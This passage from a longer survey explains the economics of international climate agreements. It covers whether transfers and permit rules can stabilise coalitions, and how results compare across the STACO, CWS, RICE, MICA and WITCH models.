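That last comparison uses a free-rider payoff of 136.5 for the large country, which questionably assumes that the four small countries would go on cooperating without it. Four identical countries cannot form a stable coalition. If one of them also left, the large country would get only 94.5 outside, and the surplus of the grand coalition would be 46 instead of 4. Even with a large benefit of 6, the surplus would then be 26 and all five countries could stay together. Theorists call countries farsighted if they anticipate such further exits, and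 Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, report that farsightedness makes more coalitions stable. The standard test ignores farsightedness, so it may understate what transfers can do when the exit of the country paying them would break up the remaining coalition.

A second large country makes the coalition harder to hold together, even if it could help pay for the transfers, because each large country can then leave and free-ride on the other. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge prove that when each country's damages are either high or low, a coalition enlarged by transfers can contain only one or two high-damage countries. The table shows roughly how many times greater the large benefit must be than the small one. The second column uses the surplus formula above because the thresholds that Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge print for a single payer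 do not match their equations. The third column agrees with their figures.

| Members in total | One large country | Two large countries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 18.2 |
| 6 | 9.2 | 32.4 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 129.5 |

With three equally large countries and at least one small one, the surplus is negative at every ratio and falls further as the large countries' benefit grows.

Finus and McGinty turn this pattern into a simple test for countries with equal costs. The test uses the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, which is the sum of the squares of each member's share of the coalition's total benefit. A coalition of s members is stable if the index is at least (s − 2)/(2s − 3). For five members the threshold is 0.429, so the example passes when the large benefit is 7 (an index of 0.438) and fails when it is 6 (0.40). As the number of members grows, the threshold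 approaches one half, so a coalition of any size is stable if a single country has about 71 per cent of the total benefit.

### Why the papers disagree about what transfers achieve

According to Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, Barrett (2001) shows that transfers can sustain far more cooperation than an agreement without them if countries differ strongly. His model has two types of country, and each country can only pollute or abate. The countries that gain little are certain to stay out of any agreement that offers no payment, so transfers bring in additional members. McGinty's *International Environmental Agreements among Asymmetric Nations* (2007), as summarised by Diamantoudi and colleagues, makes the payments through tradable permits and also finds that differences can enlarge the coalition.

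Hoel and Schneider reached the opposite conclusion in 1997. In their model, the prospect of a transfer makes countries less willing to join unpaid, which shrinks the largest stable coalition. But their countries are identical in environmental terms and differ only in the penalty they face for staying out, which represents social norms. Some would have joined under that pressure alone, and the prospect of a transfer gives them a reason to hold out for money. Whether transfers help therefore depends partly on whether the countries being paid would have signed anyway.

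The sharpest disagreement is between Finus and McGinty, who find that transfers can stabilise a grand coalition with very large gains, and Diamantoudi and colleagues, who find that transfers enlarge coalitions but hardly reduce emissions. Diamantoudi and colleagues assume that damage rises with the square of total emissions, which they stress as the main difference between their model and most others. This assumption produces carbon leakage, which does not occur when damage is linear. They could not solve the version with transfers algebraically, so they ran simulations.

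The shape of the damage function matters only when the damage is serious. For a coalition of one high-damage and four low-damage countries, Diamantoudi and colleagues find that the high-damage country must suffer 6.85 times as much as the others if damage is slight compared with the benefits of emitting. This is close to the ratio of 6.74 in the five-country example, where damage is linear. When damage is much heavier, they find that the ratio must be about 34.

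The shape of the damage function cannot explain why their large coalitions achieve so little, though. Their biggest simulation has 100 countries of each type, and those in the first group suffer about 36,600 times as much from emissions as those in the second. Transfers can keep a coalition of 102 countries stable, with two from the first group paying all 100 from the second. This lowers world emissions from 199.7 to 199.1, whereas their equations give about 154 under full cooperation, so the coalition closes about 1 per cent of the gap. It contains more than half the world's countries, but 98 of the 100 that suffer most are outside, and the members take into account almost no damage beyond what the two paying countries suffer.

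Finus and McGinty allow any distribution of benefits, including ones in which a single country or an unequal pair gains nearly everything and few other large gainers remain outside the coalition. Adding countries can bring their result closer to that of Diamantoudi and colleagues without changing the damage function. If four more countries with a benefit of 7 are added to the five-country example, transfers can still hold the original five together, and none of the newcomers wants to join. But the coalition that used to achieve full cooperation now closes only 14 per cent of the gap in abatement.

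A similar difference in assumptions helps explain why the results without transfers conflict. Pavlova and de Zeeuw's *Asymmetries in International Environmental Agreements* (2013) found that large coalitions can be stable without transfers, but that they gain little and transfers can improve on them. Diamantoudi and colleagues found no large stable coalitions without transfers and attribute this to their quadratic damage function. But they also let countries differ only in damages, while Pavlova and de Zeeuw let them differ in the benefits of emitting as well. Diamantoudi and colleagues' restriction rules out the combination of high benefits and low costs that a large coalition needs to be stable without transfers in Finus and McGinty's linear model.

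Finus and McGinty suggest that climate change meets the conditions for successful transfers, because a few big industrialised countries probably receive large shares of the benefits. They give no data for this, and even a few countries may be too many to pass their own test. Three countries that shared all the benefits equally would score only one third, which is too low for a stable coalition of more than three. The paper's subtitle became more cautious when it was published in a journal, changing from "Diversity Pays!" to "Diversity may pay!" (Finus and McGinty 2019).

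## Transfers and coalition size in the STACO model

Finus and McGinty suggested that a few large gainers could pay for a big climate coalition, but they had no data. Researchers at Wageningen University in the Netherlands have tested the idea with estimates for real regions. Ekko van Ierland and Michael Finus started the work in 2002, according to the university's project page, *STACO (Stability of Coalitions)*. In the latest version of their model, a stable coalition can achieve 68 per cent of the possible gain with transfers, compared with 2.5 per cent without them, but only if each member's payment depends on what it would get by leaving.

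### How the model works

The first version of STACO divides the world into 12 regions: the United States, Japan, the 15 countries then in the European Union, other rich countries, Eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union, energy exporters, China, India, fast-growing Asian economies (such as South Korea), Brazil and the rest of the world. A region's payoff is the present value of the damage it avoids over a century, minus the present value of its abatement costs.

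Each region receives a fixed share of the global benefit from every tonne abated. Its cost of abating q_i in a year is

α_i·q_i³/3 + β_i·q_i²/2

so one more tonne costs it α_i·q_i² + β_i·q_i.

A region acting alone counts only its own benefit from abatement, which can be far smaller than the combined benefit to all members that it counts in a coalition. Dellink, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *STACO Technical Document 3*, put the world's benefit from a tonne of carbon dioxide abated in 2011 at 47.12 dollars. Of this, 14.60 goes to Europe, 11.39 to Japan and 10.07 to the United States, but only 0.89 to China and 0.53 to India. On its own, China would stop when the next tonne cost more than 89 cents, having cut its 2011 emissions by 7 per cent. In the grand coalition, it would continue until the next tonne cost more than 47.12 dollars, for a cut of 40 per cent.

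The benefit per tonne does not depend on how much others abate, so the model has no carbon leakage. The United States cuts its 2011 emissions by 6.16 per cent whether or not Japan and Europe sign an agreement. The lack of leakage also makes the model superadditive, because an enlarged coalition could always keep its members' abatement as it was before the newcomer joined. Superadditivity is the condition that was missing from Eyckmans and Finus's proof, so in STACO their scheme does stabilise the best coalition that transfers can make stable.

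The cost estimates come from EPPA, a model of the world economy built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (Dellink, Finus and Olieman, 2005) traces the regional benefit shares, which are older, to work by the economists Samuel Fankhauser in 1995 and Richard Tol in 1997.

STACO has gone through three versions, and their results are not directly comparable:

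- STACO-1 covers carbon dioxide only and holds each region's annual abatement constant for a century. Its standard value for global benefits is 37 dollars per tonne of carbon, or about 10 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.
- STACO-2, introduced in 2009, lets abatement change over time.
- STACO-3 covers all the greenhouse gases in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. It redraws some regions, updates the costs and gives faster-growing regions higher discount rates. Global benefits start at 41 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, roughly four times the STACO-1 value, though the two versions discount differently.

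### Without transfers

Van Ierland, Finus and Dellink (2003), in *Stability of Climate Coalitions in a Cartel Formation Game*, found that stable coalitions form without transfers only if the benefits of abatement are high enough, and that even then they barely improve on no cooperation. With the standard values of STACO-1, no coalition is stable. If global benefits are at least 20 per cent higher, Japan and the European Union can form a stable pair.

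Japan and the European Union are similar, since both gain a lot from abatement and find it expensive. Finus explains that without payments only similar regions can stay together, which rules out the coalitions that would achieve the most. In his figures, world welfare is 1,960 billion dollars with no cooperation and 6,031 billion in the grand coalition. An agreement among all the industrialised regions would achieve 29 per cent of the possible gain but is not stable.

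In STACO-3, where benefits are higher, the only stable coalition without transfers is Japan and Europe, and it achieves 2.5 per cent of the possible gain. Over the century, Europe is only 15 billion dollars better off inside the coalition than outside it, on a payoff of 5,188 billion.

### Dividing the gains by a fixed key

The first STACO studies of transfers used simple sharing keys, such as population or emissions. *The Impact of Surplus Sharing on the Stability of International Climate Coalitions* (Weikard, Finus and Altamirano-Cabrera, 2004; final version 2006) compared several of these keys. The keys set the weights in the Nash bargaining rule from the four-player example, which divides the coalition's gain over no cooperation.

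For six of the keys, the table lists every coalition that Finus reports as stable. The last column is calculated from his welfare figures.

| Gains divided by | Stable coalition | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | United States, Eastern Europe, energy exporters, China | 36% |
| Economic output | European Union, China | 24% |
| Equal shares | Eastern Europe, China, India | 13% |
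| Poverty (the inverse of income per head) | China, India | 9% |
| Population | Energy exporters, China | 6% |
| The inverse of emissions | China, Brazil | 2% |
| The inverse of emissions | Eastern Europe, Brazil | 0.5% |

Transfers help, since STACO-1 has no stable coalition without them. But no key stabilises a coalition of more than four regions, and the keys based on an idea of fairness do worst. One of these divides the gain in inverse proportion to emissions, which is meant to reflect historical responsibility for climate change. Only the first two keys bring in the United States or the European Union, because they leave the rich regions a large share of the gain. The others would require large payments from rich regions to poor ones, and the rich regions would do better outside the coalition.

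China is in six of the seven stable coalitions. Weikard and colleagues found that stable coalitions generally combine regions where abatement is cheap, which are attractive partners under any rule, with regions that the key gives a large share.

Finus cautions that the ranking of the keys depends on regions caring only about their own material payoffs. If rich countries also valued reducing poverty, a rule that sent more money to poor countries might not drive the rich ones away.

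### Tradable permits

Emissions trading can also move money between members. The coalition decides how much its members may emit in total and divides that amount among them as permits. A member with more permits than it needs sells the rest to the others, so the initial allocation determines who pays whom.

*Permit Trading and Stability of International Climate Agreements* (Altamirano-Cabrera and Finus, 2006) tests seven ways of allocating permits in STACO. Two require the same percentage cut from every member, and the other five follow principles of fairness. According to Finus, some coalitions are stable under the uniform cuts, but none is stable under any of the fairness rules.

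In a related set of simulations in his survey, coalition members make a uniform cut from what they would emit without an agreement. If they choose the cut that is best for them jointly and then trade permits, Japan, the European Union, China and India form a stable coalition that achieves 25 per cent of the possible gain. If each member proposes a cut and the coalition adopts the median proposal, the best stable coalition is the United States, the European Union, China and India, which achieves 38 per cent. If the coalition adopts the lowest proposal, all five of these regions can form a stable coalition, but it achieves slightly less, 34 per cent. A less ambitious target can therefore attract more members, though it does not always bring a larger gain.

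Permits based on past emissions do worse once the model follows emissions over time. In *Dynamic Transfer Schemes and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, Nagashima, Dellink and van Ierland found no stable coalition when permits were proportional to emissions in a base year. A region with fast-growing emissions soon runs out of such permits and may have to buy more from richer, slower-growing regions, so money can flow away from the regions that most need a reason to stay. When permits followed expected emissions over the whole period, two pairs became stable, one of the European Union and China and the other of Japan and India.

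### Paying members what they would get by leaving

*Stability of international climate coalitions* (Nagashima, Dellink and colleagues, 2009) compared four approaches in STACO-2: no transfers, permits, sharing the gains by emissions, and Weikard's optimal rule (the proportional version of the almost ideal sharing scheme). With permits or sharing by emissions, only small coalitions were stable, if any. With the optimal rule, larger coalitions that included both the United States and China were stable. No rule stabilised the grand coalition.

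In the 2015 technical document on STACO-3, the best stable coalition under the optimal rule has seven members: the United States, Europe, China, India, Brazil, the rest of Europe (European countries, except Russia, that are neither in the European Union nor among its close trading partners) and the rest of the world. It achieves 68 per cent of the possible gain. Because STACO is superadditive, no other transfers among the members of a single open coalition could achieve more.

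Europe pays 2,637 billion dollars over the century and the United States pays 784 billion. China receives the most, 1,245 billion. Without this transfer, China would lose 597 billion as a member but could gain 646 billion by leaving.

Japan stays out, although it gains more from each tonne of abatement than the United States does. As an outsider it gets 13,154 billion dollars, three times what it would get with no cooperation, while contributing nothing extra. This fits the result of Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge that a coalition held together by transfers can include at most two countries with high damages. But the coalition would fail Finus and McGinty's concentration test, because its index is 0.36 and a coalition of seven needs 0.45. Their test assumes that costs are equal across members and rise with the square of abatement. Neither assumption holds in STACO, so the test can wrongly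 rule out a coalition in a calibrated model.

The seven members have a surplus of only 92 billion dollars on a worth of 25,772 billion, or about 0.4 per cent. The best available coalition will often have a small surplus, because a larger one might have paid for another member. But nobody knows the costs and damages of the next century to within 0.4 per cent, so small corrections to the data could easily change the list of members.

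The grand coalition is much further from being stable. Ten of the twelve regions would do better by leaving, and together they would need 11,480 billion dollars to stay, including 2,383 billion for China alone. Only Japan and Europe would rather stay, and they could pay at most 3,212 billion before they too preferred to leave. The shortfall of 8,269 billion is 14 per cent of the grand coalition's total worth.

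### Why an equal split drives Europe out

The seven-member coalition also shows why a rule that looks fair can fail. Together, its members gain 15,202 billion dollars compared with no cooperation. If they divided this gain equally, each would get 2,172 billion more than it would have without an agreement. The table, calculated from the technical document's figures, compares this result with what each member could get by leaving, in billions of dollars.

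| Member | No cooperation | Equal split | If it left | Share of the gain it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5,173 | 7,345 | 12,221 | 46.4% |
| United States | 3,508 | 5,679 | 8,449 | 32.5% |
| Rest of the world | 817 | 2,988 | 2,128 | 8.6% |
| Rest of Europe | 362 | 2,534 | 1,042 | 4.5% |
| Brazil | 245 | 2,416 | 711 | 3.1% |
| China | 284 | 2,455 | 646 | 2.4% |
| India | 182 | 2,354 | 483 | 2.0% |

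Under the equal split, Europe would be 42 per cent better off than with no agreement. But if it left and the other six kept cooperating, it would get 12,221 billion instead of 7,345 billion. To stay, it would have to pay the others 7,557 billion, almost three times what it pays under the optimal rule. The United States would leave too, while China would receive nearly four times what it needs to stay.

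The members' needs add up to 99.4 per cent of the gain, which leaves only 0.6 per cent to spare. Europe needs at least 46.4 per cent, but if it gets more than about 47.0 per cent, some other member will fall short. A key based on population or economic output would meet all seven needs only by luck. Even dividing the gain according to how much each member benefits from a tonne of abatement would fail, because the rest of Europe would get 3.3 per cent when it needs 4.5, and three other members would also get too little.

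The choice of weights matters more here than under the almost ideal sharing scheme, because a fixed key divides the whole 15,202 billion, including the money needed to keep each member from leaving. The almost ideal sharing scheme would set that money aside first and use its weights to divide only the remaining 92 billion.

### When damages are uncertain

All these results treat the costs and benefits as known. In the 2005 working paper, Dellink and colleagues instead drew about 40,000 sets of values from probability distributions and tested whether each coalition was stable under each set. They defined a coalition's stability likelihood as the share of draws in which it was stable. Countries learned the true values before choosing how much to abate, and there were no transfers.

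The global benefit averaged 77 dollars per tonne of carbon, with a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 245 and a 9 per cent chance of being zero or negative. For many developing regions, the standard deviation of their share of this benefit was as large as the average share or twice as large. Abatement costs varied much less.

Japan and the European Union were again the most stable coalition, but they were stable in only 24 per cent of draws. That figure falls to 15 per cent without the 9 per cent of draws in which abatement has no value, so that nobody abates and membership makes no difference. With those draws excluded, the next most stable pairs were the United States with Japan, at 6 per cent, and the United States with the European Union, at 5 per cent. The grand coalition was never stable when abatement had any value.

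On average, both Japan and the European Union did better by staying in their pair, and every other region did better by staying out. But the averages alone are misleading, because a few draws with very high benefits pulled them up. In two thirds of the draws, at least one member of the pair would have done better by leaving.

Dellink and colleagues then removed one source of uncertainty at a time. Fixing the abatement costs left the likelihood for Japan and the European Union at 24 per cent, but fixing the regional benefit shares raised it to 63 per cent. Which regions can cooperate therefore depends mainly on how climate damage is distributed among them, and much less on abatement costs.

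The published version of the study, *The stability likelihood of an international climate agreement* (Dellink, Finus and Olieman, 2007), also considers countries that never learn the true costs and benefits. Because payoffs in the model are linear in money, these countries behave as if costs and benefits were certain to equal their averages. In most earlier models with identical countries, learning made cooperation less successful, but the study found that this does not always hold when countries differ.

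Some climate economists worry about a fat tail, meaning that extreme damages are more likely than a normal distribution would imply. For countries that do not learn, a fatter tail can change the outcome in this model only by raising average damages. The title of a 2013 article by Dellink, Dekker and Ketterer, who used STACO-2, suggests that agreements would then be larger: *The fatter the tail, the fatter the climate agreement*. The first STACO results also suggest this, since Japan and the European Union formed a stable pair only once the benefits of abatement were higher. But the 2005 simulations suggest that a higher average has little effect on which coalitions are stable. When Dellink and colleagues reduced the average global benefit from 77 to 37 dollars, the stricter likelihood for Japan and the European Union stayed at 15 per cent.

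### Later studies and the age of the data

STACO is one of the five models that Lessmann and colleagues compared. Other studies have changed the rules of the agreement. Finus, Sáiz and Hendrix let members vote on who may join, and Weikard and Dellink's *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations* shows that the optimal rule is no longer optimal if countries renegotiate. The most recent study listed on the project's web page that uses the climate model is a 2016 article by Yu, Weikard, Zhu and van Ierland on carbon trading when countries have a limited choice of permit allowances.

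The data are older than these dates suggest. STACO-3 starts from the world economy of 2010 and assumes that countries signed their agreement that year. Its abatement costs are based on a 2008 study and its global damages on a 2009 survey. The regional benefit shares, which matter most for stability, are still based on estimates from the mid-1990s.

The technical document also lists an alternative set of shares that the team used with the first two versions. In this set, India receives 17 per cent of the global benefit instead of 5, the rest of the world 23 per cent instead of 7, and the 15 European Union countries 6 per cent instead of 24. Europe provides 77 per cent of the money for transfers in the seven-member coalition, which it can afford only because the model assigns it such a large share of the benefits.

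## How far transfers enlarge coalitions in other climate models

Unlike STACO, other climate models do not give Europe the highest damages. They also divide the world differently and discount the future at different rates. Economists have compared five models and found that transfers improve the best available coalition in every one. But that coalition closes only 11 per cent of the welfare gap between no cooperation and full cooperation in one model, and the whole gap in another.

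### Money from inside and outside the coalition

Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus (2006), in *Optimal Transfers and Participation Decisions in International Environmental Agreements*, studied transfers in the ClimNeg World Simulation model (CWS). The model has six regions: the United States, Japan, the European Union, China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world. According to Eyckmans and Finus, the largest stable coalitions in this model had four members. Carraro and colleagues conclude that suitable transfers could persuade almost all countries to sign. A coalition of four regions could include most countries, because the rest of the world is a single region with well over a hundred countries in it.

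Their transfers can use money from outside the coalition as well as the members' own gains. An outsider may have good reason to pay, since it benefits when the coalition grows. In the four-player example, c and d form a stable pair, and a gets 1 as an outsider. If b joined them, a would get 4 1/3, but the three members would be one unit short of what they could get by leaving. If a pays them that unit, the coalition holds and a keeps 3 1/3.

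But when several countries stay out, each would prefer that another pay, which is the free-rider problem again. Once every country has joined, no outsider remains to cover a shortage.

Dutta and Mateen (2024), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, study payments in the opposite direction, from members to non-members. In their theoretical model, an agreement attracts at most two or three countries without transfers, but at least half of all countries if members can pay individual non-members. Every country joins only if non-members can also commit to making payments.

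### Five models side by side

A 2015 paper by Lessmann and colleagues compares the models STACO, CWS, RICE, MICA and WITCH. RICE is the oldest, and CWS is a modified version of it. MICA, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, adds international trade in goods. WITCH, from the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei in Italy, describes energy technologies in detail and therefore takes much longer to run. Lessmann and colleagues tested only seven of its 8,178 possible coalitions.

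The table gives the largest number of members and the highest closing-the-gap index in each model. "Fully stable" coalitions pass the tests for both members and outsiders. Coalitions in the other columns need to pass only the test for members.

| | Regions | Fully stable, no transfers: members | Fully stable, no transfers: welfare | Internally stable, no transfers: welfare | With transfers: members | With transfers: welfare | With transfers: abatement |
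|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICA | 11 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| STACO | 12 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| CWS | 6 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WITCH | 13 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| RICE | 6 | none | – | 0.06 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

In STACO, transfers can hold together a coalition of up to nine regions, but the best coalition, which closes 68 per cent of the gap, has seven.

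Comparing the fully stable coalitions with the last three columns would overstate what transfers do, because fully stable coalitions pass both tests, while coalitions with transfers do not have to pass the one for outsiders. In MICA, ignoring that test raises the welfare index from 0.09 to 0.24 without any transfers, and transfers then raise it to 0.47. The best coalition in STACO also passes the test for outsiders, and in CWS the grand coalition has no outsiders. For the other three models, Lessmann and colleagues do not report whether outsiders would want to join the best coalition.

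Transfers also give countries many more agreements to choose from. In STACO, they can stabilise 2,130 coalitions, about half of those possible, compared with 23 that are internally stable without transfers. In CWS, only two of the 57 possible coalitions have a negative surplus. In RICE, transfers can stabilise only seven coalitions, all of them pairs. The figures for RICE and WITCH may be too low, because the search for transfers held the discount rate fixed and could have missed some that would work.

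The 2014 working paper by Lessmann and colleagues gives the same coalition sizes and gap figures, but its text contradicts them. It states that three models can stabilise the grand coalition, and that RICE has a fully stable coalition without transfers that closes 33 per cent of the gap. Its own table shows a potentially stable grand coalition only in CWS and no fully stable coalition in RICE. The published version omits both statements but still concludes that coalitions with transfers achieve "about half or more" of what full cooperation would, in both welfare and abatement. That is true of STACO and CWS, but MICA comes close only on welfare, and WITCH and RICE fall short on both.

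### Which regions pay

A region that faces high climate damages and has few cheap ways to cut emissions can afford to pay others, as Europe does in STACO. Lessmann and colleagues illustrate this with a coalition of the regions that produce at least half their output in OECD countries, which are mostly rich. In all five models, at least one member would leave this coalition if it got no payment, but which members would leave differs between models.

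The table compares each region's share of the members' damage with its share of the work. The coalition sets its carbon price to reflect the damage to all its members, so a region's damage share is the percentage by which the price falls when that region leaves.

| | MICA | STACO | CWS | WITCH | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: share of damage | 39% | 31% | 53% | 23% | 36% |
| United States: share of abatement | 21% | 40% | 55% | 50% | 53% |
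| Would the United States stay? | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Europe: share of damage | 33% | 36% | 37% | 50% | 47% |
| Europe: share of abatement | 19% | 24% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Would Europe stay? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The United States can cut a lot of emissions cheaply, so it does a large share of the abatement in most of the models. It would stay in the coalition only under MICA, where its share of the damage is well above its share of the abatement, and under CWS, where the two shares are almost equal. Europe would stay under every model, because its share of the damage is always higher than its share of the abatement.

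To see whether the same pattern holds across coalitions, Lessmann and colleagues counted how often each region receives money when transfers give every member exactly its free-rider payoff, and correlated this frequency with the region's damages. A correlation of −1 would mean that the frequency falls linearly as damages rise. The correlation is −0.96 in STACO, −0.91 in CWS and −0.80 in MICA, all statistically significant. In RICE it is −0.19, which could easily be due to chance.

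WITCH does not show the pattern at all. Its correlation is +0.27, which is also not significant and rests on only five coalitions. Oil may be part of the reason. In WITCH, when a coalition cuts emissions sharply, the world buys different grades of oil, and regions with cleaner grades export more. The three regions whose oil revenues rise most would all rather stay in the grand coalition than leave. One of them, Russia together with non-EU Eastern Europe, suffers relatively little from climate change.

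Lessmann and colleagues also conclude that high-damage regions compensate those with the most cheap abatement, but their figures support this less well. Regions with more cheap abatement receive money more often in STACO and WITCH, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.50, but neither is significant. The correlation is −0.50 in MICA and −0.86 in CWS, where it is significant. In CWS the rest of the world has both the most damage and the most cheap abatement, so the region that does most of the abatement tends to pay. China, the largest recipient in STACO's best coalition, has the highest damages in MICA.

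The size of the transfers differs between models even more than their direction. The average transfer needed for stability, discounted and added up over the whole period, is 2 billion dollars in RICE, 18 billion in MICA, 239 billion in WITCH, 532 billion in STACO and 8.3 trillion in CWS. Different discount rates explain part of this range. A dollar of damage a century from now counts for 23 cents at the 1.5 per cent rate in CWS, but for less than one cent at the rate of about 5 per cent in RICE, MICA and WITCH.

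These averages include many small coalitions that achieve little. Transfers in STACO's seven-member coalition total 3.4 trillion dollars, more than six times that model's average. The 2014 working paper gave the STACO average as 2.66 trillion dollars, five times the published figure. STACO runs in five-year steps, so the earlier figure probably counted each step's transfers as if they recurred every year.

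### How familiar sharing keys go wrong

Negotiators usually discuss simpler rules. Lessmann and colleagues tested four ways of dividing emission permits among a coalition's members:

- Equal per head: permits are proportional to population.
- Grandfathering: permits are proportional to emissions in a base year.
- Historical responsibility: permits are inversely proportional to emissions in a base year.
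- Ability to pay: permits are inversely proportional to income per head.

Members then trade permits at the coalition's carbon price.

Without transfers, the five models together have 86 internally stable coalitions. With transfers based on grandfathering there are 27, with ability to pay 19, with equal permits per head 13 and with historical responsibility 5. Transfers based on free-rider payoffs could stabilise 2,678. Grandfathering raises the number in CWS from 5 to 16, but none of the other 19 combinations of these first four rules and the five models increases it.

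The next table shows what goes wrong in coalitions that some set of transfers could stabilise. The percentage is the share of members for which the key moves money in the direction that stability requires. The second figure, calculated from the study's averages, is the amount the key moves divided by the amount needed.

| | Equal per head | Grandfathering | Historical responsibility | Ability to pay |
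|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICA | 48%, 12 times | 50%, 9 times | 71%, 29 times | 67%, 21 times |
| STACO | 56%, 2.9 times | 41%, 1.6 times | 57%, 7.5 times | 75%, 5.2 times |
| CWS | 40%, 2.2 times | 87%, 1.5 times | 85%, 7.0 times | 66%, 3.1 times |
| WITCH | 23%, 1.6 times | 54%, 1.2 times | 54%, 6.3 times | 8%, 2.3 times |
| RICE | 21%, 22 times | 50%, 4 times | 64%, 72 times | 50%, 52 times |

The average of the 20 percentages is 53, barely better than chance. A key that ignores incentives can require payments from a region that already wants to leave and give money to one that would have stayed anyway. The multiples for RICE are rough because the amount needed is so small that rounding affects them.

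Grandfathering does well in CWS because its transfers go in the right direction for 87 per cent of members and total only one and a half times the amount needed. Historical responsibility gets the direction right almost as often in CWS, but it moves seven times too much money and leaves no coalition stable. The payments are so large because the formula gives more permits to members that emitted less in the base year. If one member emitted nine units that year and another emitted one, the small emitter gets 90 per cent of the permits. If emissions remain in the same proportion, the large emitter has to buy permits for 80 per cent of the coalition's emissions.

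The ability-to-pay key moves money in the direction that stability requires for 75 per cent of members in STACO but only 8 per cent in WITCH. In STACO, Europe, Japan and the United States suffer the most damage, so taking money from the rich mostly means taking it from regions that would rather stay. In WITCH, sub-Saharan Africa and India suffer the most, so stability would often require these poor regions to pay richer ones. The key does the opposite, and such payments would be very hard to defend in a negotiation.

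Simple keys can also transfer too little money. In STACO, CWS and WITCH, allocating permits in proportion to the emissions expected without climate policy produces less than half the transfers needed.

The number of stable coalitions does not measure how much each one achieves, so a transfer key can reduce that number and still make a more effective coalition possible.

### WITCH with other damages and discount rates

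Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues (2011), in *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, studied a 12-region version of WITCH in more depth. They considered only coalitions large enough to keep greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 550 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, about twice the pre-industrial level, even if all other regions did nothing. Each coalition sets the emissions that maximise its members' joint welfare, so it may not meet this target even though it could.

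Since nobody knows the true damages, Bosetti and colleagues ran the model with low and high estimates. They combined each with two rates of pure time preference, the discount applied to future welfare merely because it is in the future. The rates were 3 per cent, as in the economist William Nordhaus's work, and 0.1 per cent, as in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. They also varied how a coalition adds up its members' welfare. One method ignores differences in wealth and puts abatement where it is cheapest. The other weights members by population, which makes developing countries and the damage they suffer count for more.

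Only the grand coalition would choose to stay below 550 ppm, and only under some of these assumptions. No set of transfers could stabilise it. Transfers could stabilise some smaller coalitions, but these would limit concentrations to 600 ppm at best, and a more ambitious target would break them up. The study's journal version, published in *Energy Policy* in 2013, reports the same findings.

Free-riding is especially attractive in WITCH because a coalition reduces climate damage to outsiders, develops clean technologies they can use, and lowers fossil fuel prices by buying less. Cheaper fuel also leads outsiders to emit more. In the five-model comparison, carbon leakage in WITCH offsets 16 per cent of the abatement by the coalition of OECD regions. In MICA, CWS and RICE, each outside region offsets less than 1 per cent.

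### What separates the models

Differences in discounting may help explain the spread in results, but a low discount rate is not enough by itself for transfers to stabilise the grand coalition. Transfers close the whole gap in CWS, which has the lowest discount rate, at 1.5 per cent. They close 68 per cent of it in STACO, where the rate averages 4.2 per cent, and less than half in the three models with rates of about 5 per cent. But when WITCH is run with a time preference of 0.1 per cent, its overall discount rate, including the allowance for rising incomes, is close to that of CWS, and transfers still could not stabilise its grand coalition.

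The overall level of damage does not explain the ranking either. Without cooperation, damage in 2100 as a share of economic output is almost three times as high in WITCH as in CWS, yet transfers achieve far more in CWS. This fits the simple algebra, in which higher benefits for everyone raise the gains from cooperation and the gains from leaving by the same factor.

How damages are distributed among regions matters more. This fits the STACO simulations, in which regional benefit shares mattered much more for stability than abatement costs. The models also differ most on this distribution. The region with the highest damages is China in MICA, Europe in STACO, sub-Saharan Africa in WITCH, and the rest of the world in both CWS and RICE, which define that region differently. The models broadly agree about where abatement is cheap.

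Agreement among the models is also weaker evidence because they are not independent. RICE, CWS and MICA share an economic framework. The regional damages in MICA and STACO derive from the same work by Fankhauser, although different regions suffer most in each model.

The change in CWS from four stable members to six is harder to explain. Lessmann and colleagues say their version was updated with new data on costs and damages, which could have raised the surplus of the grand coalition above zero, but they do not trace the change to any particular number. For a description of their version, they cite *Efficiency vs. Stability in Climate Coalitions* (Bréchet, Gerard and Tulkens, 2011), which reached nearly the opposite result with CWS. It found that transfers could prevent members from leaving most small coalitions, but not the grand coalition or most other large ones. Two sensitivity analyses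 gave the same result.

The grand coalition in CWS also fails Finus and McGinty's concentration test. The damage figures in the comparison imply an index of at most 0.34, and a six-member coalition needs 0.44 to pass. This does not prove that the grand coalition is unstable, because STACO's best coalition fails the test too. But the CWS result is the only calibrated one in which transfers achieve full cooperation, and it conflicts with earlier work on the same model, so relying on it would be unwise.

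The number of regions can make cooperation look easier than it is, but it does not determine the result. CWS and RICE both have six regions, yet they lie at opposite ends of the range. The size of the regions also matters. In CWS, a pair that includes the rest of the world closes 77 per cent of the gap without transfers, while the best coalition without that region closes only 21 per cent. The model treats the rest of the world as one government that can commit all its countries to abate. In reality, each of those countries could free-ride on the others, so the pair would require an agreement among more than a hundred states.

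## Simulations that change the rules of the agreement

The climate models compared so far use different data but the same rules: there is one open agreement, countries decide once whether to join, the remaining members keep cooperating if one leaves, and each country cares only about its own payoff. Economists have changed these rules one at a time to see which results still hold. The rule about what happens after a country leaves matters most.

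### Negotiating a second time

Weikard and Dellink let countries negotiate twice. They use a 12-region version of STACO in which abatement changes over time, and they split the century into two commitment periods. At the start of the second period, every region decides again whether to be a member.

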